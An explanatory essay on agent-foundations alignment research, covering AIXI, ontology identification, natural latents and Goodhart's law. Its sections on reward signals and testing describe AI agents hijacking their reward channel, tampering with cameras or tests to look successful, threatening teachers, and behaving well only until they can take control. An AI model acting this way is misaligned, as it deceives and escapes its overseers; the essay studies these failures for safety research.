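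$$\mathrm{Regret}_\mu(\pi,T)=\max_{\pi'}V^{\pi'}_\mu(T)-V^{\pi}_\mu(T)$$

Here *V* is the expected total reward over *T* steps, *π* is the agent's way of acting, and *π′* ranges over all possible ways of acting. An agent learns if its regret per step shrinks toward zero in every world in the class.

This is hard to achieve when a choice cannot be undone. Suppose one of two doors leads to a reward of 1 per step forever, the other leads to no reward, and the agent cannot come back. If the agent takes the left door with probability *p*, its long-run regret per step is 1 − *p* in the world where the left door is good and *p* in the world where the right door is. One of these is always at least ½, so no agent can learn to act optimally in both worlds. Kosoy calls such irreversible choices traps.

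Slow learning is another obstacle. Suppose a reward appears only after the agent types a 40-digit binary password. The password is a tiny amount of information, and typing it takes 40 keystrokes, but guessing it takes about 550 billion attempts on average. A realistic agent, like Emmy, also can't store a complete model of its world. Kosoy's response is to allow incomplete hypotheses, each of which describes some features of the world and is silent about the rest. For an incomplete hypothesis Φ, the agent picks the plan with the best guaranteed result,

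$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu\in\Phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U]$$

where *U* is how well things turn out.

Efficient algorithms with guarantees do exist, but mainly for small worlds without traps, and they usually have no built-in preference for simple explanations. Kosoy also simplifies the problem at first, but adds the limits back in a planned order. In 2018 Kosoy proposed working out first how much information an agent needs, then whether it can learn in a generous amount of time, and finally whether it can learn in a realistic amount.

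Vanessa Kosoy writes down criteria that would make an AI safe and then looks for algorithms that provably meet them, an approach that *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* calls "desiderata-first". Most researchers instead take a likely algorithm and try to make it safe. A commenter on that essay claimed that the deep-learning agents people train also satisfy regret bounds, but that nobody yet knows how to state them. Until someone can state those bounds, the guarantees cover agents that few people would want to build.

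Kosoy counts any basic feature of intelligent agency that we don't understand as relevant. An AI without the feature is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs, and an AI with it is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target that designers are likely to miss if they haven't accounted for a significant effect. This rule makes every fundamental question about agents matter, so it doesn't help researchers choose between them. A later note on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reports that the program has more ready-made problems than researchers.

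People outside MIRI's circle are also interested in the limits of computation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is looking for proofs about methods in which people or weaker AIs supervise stronger ones, and its *Computational Complexity Theory* lists impossibility results among its goals. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) studied how long capable agents would need to reach agreement with people over many objectives. Nayebi recommends avoiding in practice anything that is already inefficient for ideal, cooperative agents. Using an idealized model to rule methods out is safer than using one to show that they work, but it can still rule out methods that are useful in practice. For example, finding the best weights for a neural network is intractable in the worst case, yet developers routinely train useful networks.

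### Plans that face the hard part

By 2022 there were many more alignment plans, and Soares used a blunter test to sort them. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, he asked whether each plan would solve the central difficulty if it succeeded on its own terms. He thinks that difficulty is a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly carry over to many new areas but its good behavior does not.

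Training an AI to be truthful failed this test. Soares argued that it requires a way to make a powerful AI pursue a goal we choose, and that nobody can do this even for a goal about diamond, which is easier to define than truth. Wentworth's work on natural abstractions passed, although Soares doubted its main hypothesis. Work by Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant also passed, but Soares guessed that such research would need a century at the past decade's pace. Soares supported interpretability but expected it to play a smaller role unless it succeeded wildly. Most of the essay consists of imagined conversations, which Soares warned might misrepresent the people in them.

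A plan's expected value is roughly its chance of success times the good it would do if it succeeded. Soares looks almost entirely at the second factor, and would like to see a hundred fairly independent long shots. This makes sense if modest work is worth nothing when the sharp left turn comes. If there is no such turn, researchers who apply Soares's test will reject most of the work that would have helped. They may not find out in time whether the turn is coming, because Soares doesn't expect much more evidence before it does.

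In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), John Wentworth offers an explanation for why so few people work on the hard part of alignment. Wentworth begins with the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth then imagines two new researchers. Alice spends a few months on a hard problem, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob picks an easier problem and gets results, so he stays and funders keep paying him. Wentworth argues that when this happens across a field, most people end up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with about the technical skill of a physics postdoc and letting them form a mostly separate community.

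The model is plausible, but Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problems might also be the right ones, assumes that they mostly aren't, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. One later reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritization by tractability. MIRI also filtered for tractability, but only after asking what would be left of the problem if it were easier, while Bob starts with what he can do. A field that followed Wentworth might reject useful work because it is easy. It might also keep a brilliant physicist for years on a question that has no answer, since Alice's lack of progress looks the same whether her problem is hard or badly posed.

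### Looking for a story in which it fails

In 2021, Paul Christiano described a method that produces more definite verdicts. He proposes a training algorithm and then tries to tell a plausible story in which it yields an AI that deliberately deceives people and resists correction. He rejects the algorithm if he finds such a story, even if it is unlikely. He also rejects it if it would leave its users unable to compete with less careful developers.

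Christiano considered an AI that plans by predicting what its cameras will show, while people rate the predicted videos. The AI may come to understand the world better than the raters do. A plan could then involve tampering with the cameras in a way no rater would notice, and its predicted video could look better than video of any real future. Christiano wasn't sure this would ever happen, but he found no contradiction in it, so he counted the algorithm as a failure.

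A story about how a proposal fails can itself be flawed. Christiano objected to a later proposal by imagining an AI that models the world atom by atom. The story was inconsistent, because the AI's computer is part of the world and cannot simulate itself in that detail, but a version with a less detailed model held up. A researcher can go through several rounds of this reasoning in the time it takes to run one large experiment. One reader objected that nobody fully controls what an algorithm learns, and that this complaint would rule out every proposal. Christiano asks for more than this complaint. He wants a concrete account of how the bad outcome comes about, but how concrete it must be is a matter of judgment.

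Christiano put the chance of finding an algorithm that passes his test at 25 to 50 percent. He thought it about as likely as not that theory would produce no big insights and only experiments would matter. The obvious risk of his method is discarding an algorithm that fails in a far-fetched case but works well in all real ones. Training on human ratings fails the test, but companies have used it to make chatbots much more helpful.

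The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, now spends much of its time on narrower questions. ARC wants to estimate how a network will behave from its weights, without running it on sample inputs, to catch failures too rare to appear in tests. Its researchers conjecture that for any type of network, such an estimate can do at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random weights. These problems are unusually easy to share out because ARC can give each type of network to an academic who already knows it well. But random networks are an easier case than trained ones, and ARC does not yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of the harder task, which is to find and describe the structure in a network's weights.

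### Fast feedback and current models

Researchers who work by experiment usually prefer problems that they can observe in current models and test quickly. They may still think alignment is hard. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* calls the alignment of superhuman systems unsolved and badly neglected, but also "an ML problem" that scientists can study better as models advance. Quick tests are valuable because guesses about what will work are often wrong, and an experiment can correct them within days.

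After years of theoretical work, Stuart Armstrong told Soares that philosophy and mathematics had gone as far as they could for now, and that practical experiments were needed to produce the next theoretical insights. Armstrong's group used pictures of faces with words written on them. In the labeled pictures the expression always matched the word, so a classifier could learn to sort them by either one. The unlabeled pictures included mismatches, such as a smiling face marked "SAD", and the classifier was supposed to detect that two rules fit its labels and ask which one people meant. Armstrong considered this a small version of a general problem, in which a goal that was clear in familiar situations becomes ambiguous in new ones. Soares thought the technique was worth having but shallow, because it doesn't explain how to make a powerful AI pursue the chosen rule at all. MIRI's procedure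 would probably have ruled out the experiment, along with the rest of image recognition.

The experimenters' criteria would have excluded logical uncertainty in 2014, since there was no model to test it on. They would also exclude any failure that appears only in systems more capable than those available, the kind that most worries Soares and Christiano. Requiring relevance to current models has another drawback, because whatever makes a model more reliable also tends to make it a better product. *What just happened?* argues that "pragmatic" alignment research helped the three leading AI companies push toward more powerful systems in the name of safety. Soares and Fallenstein had added their "focused" requirement in 2014 to avoid contributing to such a push.

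## What goes wrong when an AI's own world model is a black box?

The oldest objection to black boxes in agent foundations predates today's language models. It concerns AIXI, an agent that models the world with opaque programs. In 2015, nobody at MIRI knew how to give such an agent a goal about anything beyond its own inputs, even with unlimited computing power.

### One cycle of AIXI

Before AIXI has observed anything, its beliefs consist only of the prior weights 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>, which favor short programs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) traces these weights to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work.

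In each cycle the agent acts and then receives an observation and a reward. In the last cycle it plans for, AIXI's full action rule reduces to

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{q\text{ fits the history}}2^{-\ell(q)}\,r_k(q,a)$$

Here *a* is an action the agent could take, and *r<sub>k</sub>*(*q*, *a*) is the reward that program *q* outputs in response in cycle *k*. "Arg max" picks the action that makes the sum largest. When more cycles remain, AIXI compares whole plans in the same way and allows for what it will learn as it carries them out.

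Suppose AIXI faces a box with a red button and a blue one. It has pressed red once, got nothing, and has one press left. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose only three programs exist:

- *A* (10 bits) pays 1 for every press of red and nothing for blue.
- *B* (12 bits) pays 1 for every press of blue and nothing for red.
- *C* (13 bits) pays 1 for every second press of red and nothing for blue.

AIXI discards *A*, which would have given a reward for the first press. *B* is one bit shorter than *C*, so it has twice the weight. The expected reward is therefore 2/3 for blue and 1/3 for red, and AIXI presses blue.

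AIXI never needed to know why *B* pays for blue. It used the program's length and output. *B* might simulate springs and wires, or it might just look up the answer in a list. Hutter (2012) writes in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that "Any ontology is implicit in these programs". Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a stranger case, in which a program predicts AIXI's observations by simulating a huge universe where an advanced civilization evolves, then giving that civilization a reason to work out what AIXI will see next. AIXI would treat this program like any other of the same length and accuracy.

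This indifference is useful for an agent whose only goal is reward. Because AIXI only needs a program to produce the right output, it can in principle learn about any computable environment. Hutter reports that a practical approximation of AIXI learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules. But with some priors, AIXI may never learn to act well. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a "dogmatic" prior that makes the agent strongly believe that departing from some arbitrary course of action will bring zero reward forever.

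### Why the agent goes after the reward signal

Soares's box of test questions had to be indestructible because AIXI's rule contains no term for whatever the reward is supposed to measure. If AIXI can set its own reward, the rule favors doing so.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, modeled this with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs before they reach it. Let *p* be the probability the agent assigns to having such a box, and let *r̄* be the average reward it would get by leaving the box alone. Rewards run from 0 to 1. If the agent uses the box, it expects at least *p*, since a working box always delivers a 1. If it doesn't, it expects at most *p r̄* + (1 − *p*), even on the generous assumption that it gets full reward whenever there is no box. So it will use the box once

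$$p>p\,\bar r+(1-p),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that averages half the maximum reward needs to be 67% sure. One that averages 0.9 needs to be 91% sure, so giving the agent more reward delays the problem but doesn't remove it. Ring and Orseau present this as an argument, not a rigorous theorem, and assume the agent has already explored enough to become that sure.

Hutter thought AIXI probably wouldn't hack its own reward, because it would then die and lose its future rewards, though he did expect it to manipulate or threaten its teacher. But the risk of death can also have the opposite effect. Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose code the environment can alter. They argued that, under some simplifying conditions, the best reward maximizer with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code, because it already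 has its maximum reward and needs only to keep anyone from taking it away. Hutter seems to have changed his mind. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2020 paper he co-wrote, accepts that AIXI can't be made to solve arbitrary tasks because it eventually turns to hijacking its reward.

A designer could drop the reward and define the goal directly in terms of what the agent observes. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) considers an agent that scores points when its video feed shows smiling human faces. The agent can put a photograph of a smiling crowd in front of the camera and keep it there. Better cameras make this harder, but the agent will still do what its designers wanted only if that is the easiest way to get the right picture. Punishing it for tampering may work for a while, but an agent that understands who controls the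 punishment has reason to behave well until it can take control itself.

Ring and Orseau reached a similar result for an agent with a goal about its observations and for one rewarded only for correct predictions, which can use the box to give itself inputs that are easy to predict. Of the four kinds of agent they studied, only the one that seeks knowledge would not keep using the box, because inputs it wrote itself would teach it nothing about the world. This is only limited reassurance, since few people want an AI whose sole goal is knowledge.

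These results also make a high intelligence score harder to interpret. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. Soares points out that an agent with a very high score is also extremely good at taking over its reward channel.

### A goal about carbon atoms

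In his 2015 MIRI essay about the Jupiter-sized computer, Soares gives the computer a goal that seems to avoid all this, which is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. The goal is about matter, so a picture of a diamond doesn't count. It is also exactly defined, since diamond consists of carbon atoms each covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Soares sets aside every question about what people really want.

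Arbital sketches how such an agent could work if its world model came in a convenient format. Suppose the model stores each atom as a record, with the number 6 for carbon and a list of the atoms it has bonds to. A short program could then count the diamond in any predicted world *W*:

$$D(W)=\text{number of type-6 atoms in }W\text{ with exactly four neighbors, all of type 6}$$

The agent would choose its actions as AIXI does, but with *D* in place of the reward.

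AIXI can't use this rule, because its programs don't supply a *W*. A program *q* has a memory of ones and zeros that change as it runs. If *q* predicts the camera well, some pattern in that memory presumably corresponds to the carbon in front of the camera, but nothing labels the pattern. Another program with identical predictions may store the same facts differently, or may be simulating a civilization that makes the predictions. The designers can interpret a program's output because they know what a camera feed looks like, but they have no general procedure for interpreting its memory.

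To compare plans by how much diamond they produce, an agent has to look inside each prediction and count the diamond, so Soares wants world models that someone can inspect. An agent that maximizes reward doesn't have to look inside, because the program that models the world prints the reward as part of its output. The problem of identifying diamond inside a world model is an example of the ontology identification problem from Soares and Fallenstein's agenda.

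One possible response is to forbid opaque hypotheses. Arbital suggests having the agent explain its observations in a more structured language, such as a network of causes and effects. The agent could then look up "whatever causes pictures of diamonds", a phrase with no clear meaning inside an arbitrary program. But Arbital also warns that the best explanation in the new language might be a network that simulates some other program, which would leave the designers with the original problem.

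### When the atoms disappear

The format could also be wrong about physics. In one thought experiment, programmers around 1900 know about atoms but not about protons or quantum mechanics. They build an agent, which Arbital calls AIXI-atomic, that considers only universes made of classical atoms. Counting diamond is easy in every universe it considers. They give it a tamper-proof computer and switch it on in our universe.

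The agent soon sees experimental results that classical atoms can't easily explain. A human scientist would conclude that atoms have parts, but none of AIXI-atomic's hypotheses allow for this. The simplest remaining explanation is that a gigantic computer, itself built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the agent's webcam. So AIXI-atomic tries to make diamond in the world outside this imaginary computer. It is unclear what it would do in the real world, and it may ignore the carbon there.

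In effect, the programmers unintentionally built an agent that cares only about carbon with no smaller parts. An agent that gives zero probability to universes made of quarks behaves the same as one that believes in them but doesn't care what happens there.

Peter de Blanc named the general problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He says an agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces its model of the world and its goal no longer has a clear meaning in the new one. His first example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model without atoms, it needs a way to translate the goal.

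De Blanc tried out a method on a very small case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five. Let *φ*(*t* | *s*) be the degree to which position *s* in the new model corresponds to position *t* in the old one. The translated goal is

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{t}\varphi(t\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(t)$$

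To find *φ*, de Blanc's program searched for two translations, one in each direction, that let the two models simulate each other as closely as possible. Translating a position into the old model, taking a step there and translating back should give nearly the same prediction as taking the step in the new model. In the best of ten runs, each end of the new corridor matched the same end of the old one, and the translation split the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle positions. The translated goal gave a value of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

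The right answer is less clear if the goal changes slightly. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third position from the left in the original corridor of four. De Blanc's *φ* gives a value of 1 to the fourth position in the new corridor and about 0.5 to the third. That is correct if the goal meant "one step short of the right-hand end" and wrong if it meant "two steps from the left". These were the same place in the original corridor, so the programmers had no reason to say which they meant. De Blanc also described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

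Real concepts can split in the same way. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. A diamond maker that has just learned about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 counts. Arbital compares this to people asking how much they should care about chimpanzees, whose minds have some but not all of the parts of a human mind. More physics or biology won't settle these questions, because they are partly about values.

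According to Arbital, this problem is likely to arise early, because an AI will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamond long before it discovers what quarks are made of. People seem to cope with such changes by starting at a middle level of detail. They learn about rocks first and later find out that rocks consist of atoms and atoms of smaller things, but they keep the concept of a rock throughout. In 2015 Soares knew of no algorithm for doing this, even an impractical one.

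### Natural latents

A better approach might be to find concepts that carry over from one model to another. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when concepts are guaranteed to do this. They start from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's point that two models can make exactly the same predictions and still have completely different internal structures. AIXI's programs are an extreme case of this.

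A latent is a variable that a model uses but that nobody observes directly, such as the temperature of a gas. Suppose *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are two things that people can observe, for example the states of two separate regions of the gas. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent Λ natural if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

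This means that once you know Λ, learning *X*<sub>1</sub> tells you nothing more about *X*<sub>2</sub>. Everything the two have in common goes through Λ. The second condition is redundancy:

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=0\quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0$$

*H* is entropy, the average number of bits of uncertainty that remain, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. This condition means you can work out Λ from either observation alone. Temperature approximately meets both conditions, since you can tell the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from any reasonably large region of it, and distant regions have almost nothing else in common.

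*Natural Latents: The Concepts* uses an example with two artists. Suppose Alice draws a green line with probability ½ and a purple line with probability ½. She copies only the green part and sends the copy to Bob, who adds his own purple line with probability ½. The pictures are related, because both have a green line half the time, while two independent pictures would both have one a quarter of the time.

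The natural latent is whether there is a green line. If you know this, the chance that both pictures have a purple line is ½ × ½ = ¼, as it should be for independent events, so mediation holds. Redundancy holds because you can tell from either picture whether there is a green line. Alice's whole picture also mediates, but it isn't redundant, because Bob's picture leaves you with 1 bit of uncertainty about whether Alice drew a purple line.

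Suppose another mind models the same pictures with its own concepts. Its latent might be Alice's whole picture, or Bob's, or something else that accounts for the connection between them. You can work out from any such latent whether there was a green line. Wentworth and Lorell prove in general that if Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ determines Λ′, because anything you can read off both observations must have gone through the mediator.

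This also works approximately, which matters because exact natural latents are rare. (If noise makes every combination of *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> possible, the only exact redundant variable is a constant.) Let *ε*<sub>med</sub> and *ε*<sub>red</sub> be the errors in the two conditions, measured in bits. For two observations, the result is

$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\le\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

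Wentworth and Lorell use the example of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The two majorities nearly always match, so seeing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. Given the coin's bias, the batches are independent, so *ε*<sub>med</sub> is 0. The bias therefore determines the first majority to within about 0.12 bits, and so does any other variable that fully accounts for the connection between the batches.

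Suppose one mind's latent is a mediator. By the main theorem, that latent is guaranteed to be computable from whichever mediator another mind uses if and only if the first mind's latent is natural. Naturalness is necessary because the other mind could use *X*<sub>1</sub> itself as its latent, or *X*<sub>2</sub>, since either one trivially mediates between the two. The first mind's latent must then be computable from each of them alone, which is the redundancy condition.

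This could help with an ontological crisis. If temperature is a natural latent over regions of a gas, then any later theory that makes the same predictions about those regions and fully explains how they are related must contain enough information to compute the temperature, whether or not it mentions atoms. De Blanc's agent could then keep its goal. Wentworth and Lorell don't apply the theorem to diamond, and doing so would require finding the right pair of observations.

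The guarantee holds only if the two minds divide the world into *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> in the same way and predict exactly the same things about them. They can disagree about everything else. But an agent usually adopts a new theory because it makes different predictions, and in practice two minds will agree only approximately. *Natural latents are not robust to tiny mixtures* gives a counterexample in which two agents make very similar predictions, but the information in their natural latents differs by more than any small bound would allow. So a theorem that tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy may not tolerate even small differences between the agents' predictions.

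The theorem also shows only that a translation exists. Two minds that share a natural latent still have to find out which word, or which pattern in a network, goes with which latent. And many situations have no interesting natural latent. The result is more progress than anyone had made on the diamond problem by 2015, but it only concerns what minds can translate, and an agent needs more than a translation to pursue diamond.

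### Can't we just ask a language model?

Today's language models seem to make much of this unnecessary. Nobody had to define carbon for them, yet you can ask one whether a photograph of a diamond is a diamond, or whether carbon-14 counts, and get a sensible answer.

A commenter on Arbital's page made a version of this objection before such models existed. The commenter thought the problem came from the diamond example, which is so simple that it tempts people to write a world model by hand and point to the diamond in it. Nobody expects to specify human values that way. An agent that learned from experience what "programmer" means could use the same process to learn a new theory of physics, and would probably revise its beliefs about the word along with its other beliefs. The page had described an AI that is told to consult its programmers and might look for things made of carbon atoms, find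 only quantum fields, and conclude that it had no programmers. If the commenter is right, this wouldn't happen to an agent that learns its concepts. The commenter still saw a real problem in getting agents to care about things in the world, and objected mainly to the page's way of describing it.

Having a concept of diamond is different from having a goal that refers to diamond, and both are different from keeping that goal directed at real diamond when the system pursues it very hard.

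Current models have the concept of diamond, by any ordinary standard. Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that neural networks contain what look like representations of human concepts, and that different networks largely converge on similar ones. This counts against the strongest fear about opaque programs, that a good predictor might store its knowledge in a form with no resemblance to ours. Methods for finding such concepts inside networks exist, though how well they work is a separate question. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel also proved that any agent able to handle a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from the way the agent chooses its actions. To become more capable, the agent has to learn a more accurate model. So such an agent will have a world model even if nobody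 designed it around one, although someone who extracts the model may still have to find the concept of diamond in it.

There is weaker evidence that these models can carry their concepts through a crisis. A language model can move easily between "carbon atom" and "nucleus with six protons", but it learned both descriptions from people who had already worked out how they fit together. This doesn't show that it could discover new physics and decide without help what the old words should now refer to.

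Developers can already point a model's goal at a concept to some extent. If you ask an agent to fix a bug or order a diamond ring, it usually tries to do so. But its developers trained it by scoring outputs, and a score depends on what the scorer could see. The goals "produce diamond" and "produce what the scorer will accept as diamond" lead to the same behavior as long as the scorer is never fooled. Stuart Armstrong's classifier had the same ambiguity because every smiling face in its labeled pictures also had the right word on it. Understanding a task's purpose doesn't guarantee that a model will pursue it, since coding models that can explain what a test is for have sometimes tampered with the test to pass it.

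Using a language model's understanding directly to judge plans could still run into Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once something optimizes it. Suppose a separate program searches for plans and describes the future each would bring about, and a language model rates each future by how much diamond it contains. The model is a far better judge than a camera that counts smiling faces, because it excludes photographs and can read descriptions that no hand-written formula could handle. But the search still maximizes a rating. If some descriptions lead the model to report diamond where there is none, a strong search may choose them, though a weak one will probably miss them.

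No one has shown that any current system's goal would still match the concept under optimization as strong as MIRI has in mind. Natural latents don't guarantee this either, as we can see in the coin example. The 0.058 bits is an average over all possible coins, and nearly all of it comes from the roughly 6% of coins that are within about three percentage points of fair. For other coins, the two majorities almost never disagree. But someone who wanted them to disagree and could pick the coin would pick a fair one, and the majorities would then disagree about half the time.

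## Why is good behavior in tests not enough?

Developers mostly judge an AI system by its outputs. They give it tasks, score the results, and train it further where the scores are poor. Agent foundations researchers object that a system can score well for reasons that stop applying outside the test. The evolved circuit that Soares cites is an example, because it relied on a signal from a nearby computer.

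Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip. Layzell gave a genetic algorithm ten transistors and a board of programmable switches that could connect them in almost any way. Each candidate ran on the real board while a computer measured its output for 2 milliseconds, long enough for 50 cycles at the target rate. The score was

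$$\text{score}=\begin{cases}a+k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}}-|f_{\text{target}}-f|\bigr) & \text{if } f>60\text{ Hz}\\[4pt] a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *a* is the strength of the output, *f* its average frequency, *f*<sub>min</sub> and *f*<sub>max</sub> the lowest and highest frequencies measured, and *k* a constant. The longer term in the formula rewards a steady signal at the right frequency. Layzell included *a*, which rewards any strong output, even noise, because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates and the algorithm needed something to reward at the start.

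Half of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency jumped around. These were the radios, and they scored well because the signals they picked up happened to be steady enough for 2 milliseconds.

Like the first test, the oscilloscope measures output, so this failure shows only that the first test was too short. The circuits that passed are more troubling. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed a typical circuit's frequency by as much as 30%. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, Layzell had evolved circuits that worked only with the oscilloscope attached, because they used it as a path to ground. You could test for any of these dependencies, but only if you thought of it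 first.

Bird and Layzell, who were studying how evolution produces new senses, still counted the radio as a success. They noted that a more constrained search would produce circuits that are easier to understand but lose the advantages of unconventional designs.

### Proxies and True Names

Layzell's score was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what he wanted. *Why Agent Foundations?* (Wentworth, 2022) illustrates Goodhart's law with a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made and got tiny, useless ones, then switched to total weight and got lumps of steel.

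Wentworth then considers a deliberately crude plan for alignment, in which people label outcomes as good or bad and developers train an AI to produce the good ones. The labels will sometimes be wrong, so the AI learns to produce things that look good to people. Even with perfect labels, the AI may learn a goal that matches them only in the situations it trained on. Wentworth compares this AI to humans, who use condoms even though evolution selected their ancestors for having children. Either AI would look fine at first, because things that look good usually are good, but it becomes dangerous when it searches very hard for whatever scores highest.

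Wentworth disagrees with the many people who conclude that every measure breaks under enough pressure. In his example, engineers want to stop a secure device from leaking its internal signals by radio, so they design it so that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the internal ones. An adversary can still recover information by using more complicated statistics.

A small case shows how this can happen. Suppose the secret *X* is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the device leaks *Y* = *X*². The covariance, which is zero exactly when the correlation is, comes to

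$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)=E[X^3]-E[X]\,E[X^2]=0-0\times\tfrac23=0$$

Yet an eavesdropper who sees a 0 knows the secret, and one who sees a 1 has only two possibilities left. The eavesdropper can guess right two times out of three, compared with one in three without the leak. Mutual information measures what correlation missed. It is the number of bits by which seeing *Y* reduces the uncertainty about *X*, or equally the other way around:

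$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)=\tfrac23\log_2\tfrac32+\tfrac13\log_2 3-0\approx 0.92\text{ bits}$$

The secret is log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.58 bits, so more than half of it leaks. If the mutual information were zero, *X* and *Y* would be independent, and no analysis of *Y* could improve on a blind guess at *X*. Wentworth calls a definition like this a True Name, a mathematical formulation that still means what people intended even when someone optimizes very hard against it. He wants True Names for goals, optimization, world models and other parts of agency.

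The guarantee covers only the signals that the engineers included. Let the secret be a random bit *K*, let the device's power use reveal another random bit *E*, and let the radio signal *R* be 1 when *K* and *E* differ and 0 when they match. The radio signal alone tells an eavesdropper nothing, but anyone who also watches the power use can work out *K* exactly:

$$I(K;R)=0\qquad\text{but}\qquad I(K;R,E)=1\text{ bit}$$

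So a True Name protects against clever uses of a known channel, but engineers still have to find the channels. Someone with the right definition of a leak could overlook the power cable, just as Layzell's score did not account for the radio.

### Approximation and generalization

Leakage in real equipment is never exactly zero, and no finite set of measurements could confirm it if it were. Wentworth argues that a True Name doesn't have to be exact, because Goodhart's law is about a failure to generalize, and a slightly wrong proxy can still generalize.

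Let *U*(*x*) be the true value of a plan *x*, and let *V*(*x*) be a proxy that is never off by more than *ε* for any plan at all. If *x̂* is the plan with the highest proxy score and *x*\* is the best plan, then

$$U(\hat x)\ \ge\ V(\hat x)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ V(x^*)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ U(x^*)-2\varepsilon$$

The first and last steps use the error limit, and the middle step holds because *x̂* has the highest score. If a rater is never wrong by more than 1 point out of 100, even the strongest optimizer loses at most 2 points.

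There is no such limit if the proxy is accurate only on the cases people have tested. Suppose one plan in a million is terrible but gets full marks. A thousand random tests have about a 0.1% chance of including one. If a system considers *n* random plans and chooses the highest-scoring one, the chance that at least one of these bad plans is among them is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^n$$

If each plan independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, a system that searches a thousand plans has a 0.1% chance of finding at least one harmful plan. That chance rises to 63% for a million plans and over 99.99% for ten million. A clean test record is therefore good evidence about a system that searches few plans, but becomes poor evidence as the search grows.

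The first result depends on the limit holding everywhere. When there are too many plans to test, establishing that takes an argument that covers the untested ones, such as a proof from a definition. This is a good reason to want theory, but developers can also keep the system from searching so hard or straying so far from what they have tested. Companies that train chatbots on human ratings commonly penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point. This reduces performance somewhat, and safety still depends on how the system behaves within the range it is kept to.

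### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four different failures covered by the term "Goodhart's law". Better tests help with some of these failures more than others.

Regressional failure is the mildest kind. If a score is the true value plus random noise, the candidate with the highest score has probably been lucky. When value and noise both follow bell curves with the same spread, candidates who score 4 points above the mean have a true value only 2 points above it on average. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is harmless in this simple case because choosing a higher score still gives you a better candidate on average.

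Extremal failure happens when optimization moves into a region where a previously observed relationship no longer holds. For example, someone who measures wind near the ground may learn how its speed depends on height, but that relationship changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Testers can catch this kind of failure only if they can create the extreme conditions beforehand, which may be impossible if those conditions involve an AI much more capable than any they have.

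In causal failure, acting on the measure changes how it relates to the goal. A builder who covers a windy site with windmills will slow the wind. Raising students' grades doesn't teach them anything. You can often find such problems by trying the intervention on a small scale.

Adversarial failure involves another agent with its own aims. In a story that may not be true, British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Adversarial failure is the hardest kind to fix with tests, since whoever is gaming the old test can adapt to the new one. The evolved radio was similar in that the algorithm found another way to score highly that the experimenters had not considered, although the algorithm had no aims of its own.

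### A theorem about incomplete evaluation

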